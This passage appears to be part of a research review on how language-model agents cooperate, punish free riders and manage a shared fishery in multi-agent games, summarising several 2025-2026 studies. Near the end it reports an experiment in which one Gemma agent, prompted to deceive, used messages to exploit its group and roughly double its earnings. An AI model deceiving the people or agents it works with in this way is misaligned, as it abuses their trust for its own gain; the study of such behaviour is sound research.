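Claude's rate amounts to about four punishments in 7,200 encounters, counting all five runs and both games in each generation. So few punishments can hardly have raised the agents' resources directly. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise them, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The difference could also be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs.

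In the runs without punishment, the outcome may have depended on how cooperative the agents were at the start, as it does in populations of moralists and defectors. In the three runs where Claude agents became cooperative, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 percent on average. In the two that failed, it gave 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some level of cooperation is bound to end in defection, although five runs are too few to locate that level. Agents in these runs could still refuse to give to ungenerous recipients, which, unlike punishment, saved the donor money.

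Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change which models cooperated. But donors in this game get nothing back from their own gifts at any multiplier, so the game has no synergy threshold like the one in the public goods game.

The newcomers serve as mutants, and the model generates their strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Hintze and Adami drew their mutants evenly, but these newcomers reflect the model's bias, which could raise or lower cooperation even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes note that they would need to test newcomers against an unchanging population to confirm this.

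Fines can also affect which assigned strategies spread. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), eight agents started with assigned strategies, some defecting and some punishing. Defectors took over by the second iteration when the model chose the size of the punishments, but the population moved entirely to cooperative strategies when the researchers set higher values. This shows that large enough fines favour cooperation, but not that a model would choose to punish, because the prompts told agents which strategy to follow.

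*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) applies selection to the written rules of whole teams. Three cooperators and three free riders play 20 rounds at r = 1.5, and a punisher pays 0.3 units for each unit it takes from a target. Because each team receives a single score, selection does not favor members who avoid paying to punish over teammates who do pay.

A group can also punish members who fail to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents evolved this rule. But when prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents who punished cheating were punished for it.

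### A shared fishery

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied villages of ten agents that fish from one lake. The lake is a common-pool resource, so the game has no synergy factor. Each round, agents chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, learned how well others were doing and voted on a rule for the village. Some villages consisted of simple programmed agents and others of language models. Only the villages of programmed agents provide evidence about the effect of punishment.

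In those runs, the lake could hold 300 fish and a fine took 10 or 14 from its target. When the researchers switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation didn't last as long and the fish ran out faster than when punishment remained available. In a separate test with 100 runs per setting, heavier fines generally helped villages last longer when fish regrew at moderate rates.

However, the paper lists the cost of punishing as 0, so these punishers gave up nothing. Agents copied their successful peers' fishing effort, monitoring and preferred catch limit, but not their tendency to punish offenders. Fines clearly deterred overfishing, but the runs could not show whether costly punishment would spread. (There is also an inconsistency in the comparison of selfish and altruistic agents. The text describes the selfish ones as punishing less, but the parameters give them a 40 to 50 percent chance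 of punishing and the altruistic ones 10 percent at most.)

In the language-model villages, the prompt told agents that punishing would cost them something, but the paper gives no separate figure for these runs, so the cost may have been 0 there too. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per setting. When fish regrew quickly, villages running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B:

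| What agents could use | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Village vote, but no learning from peers | 27.1 |
| Learning from peers, but no vote | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Voting on a rule helped, while learning from successful peers made little difference on its own. Gupta and colleagues also credit punishment with helping cooperation evolve across models, but they never removed it from these runs, so its effect is unknown. Survival is also an awkward measure of that effect, because a run ended when the fish ran out or the first villager starved. Villages could therefore fail by fishing too little, and a heavy fine could push a villager's payoff below zero.

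Free riding can be very profitable for language-model agents when nobody can fine them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested groups of four agents running Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each round, agents either harvested apples or cleaned up so that apples would keep growing. The researchers prompted one agent to deceive the rest and gave the other three no motive beyond maximising their own payoffs.

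Without messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.92 a round and its companions earned 2.03 each. When agents could send messages, the deceiver earned 7.87 and its companions 1.21 each. Messages did not help deceivers this way in a two-player game, because a partner could stop cooperating with them. In the group, an agent that stopped cleaning would have hurt everybody, and agents had no way under the rules to penalize only the deceiver.

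### Games the model may already know

A model may cooperate because it recognises the game. Anagnou and Salge note that prompts often name the public goods game and state its payoffs. They also object that experimenters tell agents what is at stake, so the results largely follow from the payoffs supplied and do not show what models would treat as important on their own.

They propose removing the agents' ability to reward or punish one another and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If it persists and the agents never enforced it, the model may be reproducing a pattern that human communities maintain. Teo's comparison comes close to this test. The Qwen models contributed slightly more without punishment, so fines did not sustain their contributions.

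A model may recognise the game even when it is disguised. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold theirs as a community project with the same payoffs, and ran it once with each of two models. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 94 percent of its tokens, and the share of free riders with o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 percent. Anagnou and Salge found that removing a famous name from a different game changed nothing, but they note that the model could still have recognised the structure. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid recall by not giving agents a payoff formula, but their scenario of villagers overfishing a shared lake is a standard example of the tragedy of the commons, so a model could easily recognise that too.

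In the last round of a game, a player who reasons only about its own payoff has no future cooperation to protect and should stop contributing. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it was in the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. But Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which more capable models did defect in the last round. Models that respond to payoffs like this might follow the threshold formula more closely. The punishment results above for Llama, Qwen, Claude and the OpenAI models all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

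Small changes in a prompt can also affect the outcome. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one-sentence rules of behaviour to agents' descriptions in a public goods game and compared 268 configurations across four models. Some effects held across models and wordings. But different ways of telling agents to dislike inequality could have opposite effects on the outcome, and moving a sentence within the description could change its effect. A measured synergy threshold might therefore depend on the prompt.

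Further training can change a model's habits more deeply than a prompt can. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, in organisations of up to nine agents that all learned from the organisation's total reward. In separate tests of collective action, reported in November 2026, cooperation did not improve uniformly. It still depended on the incentives in each situation and on enforcement.
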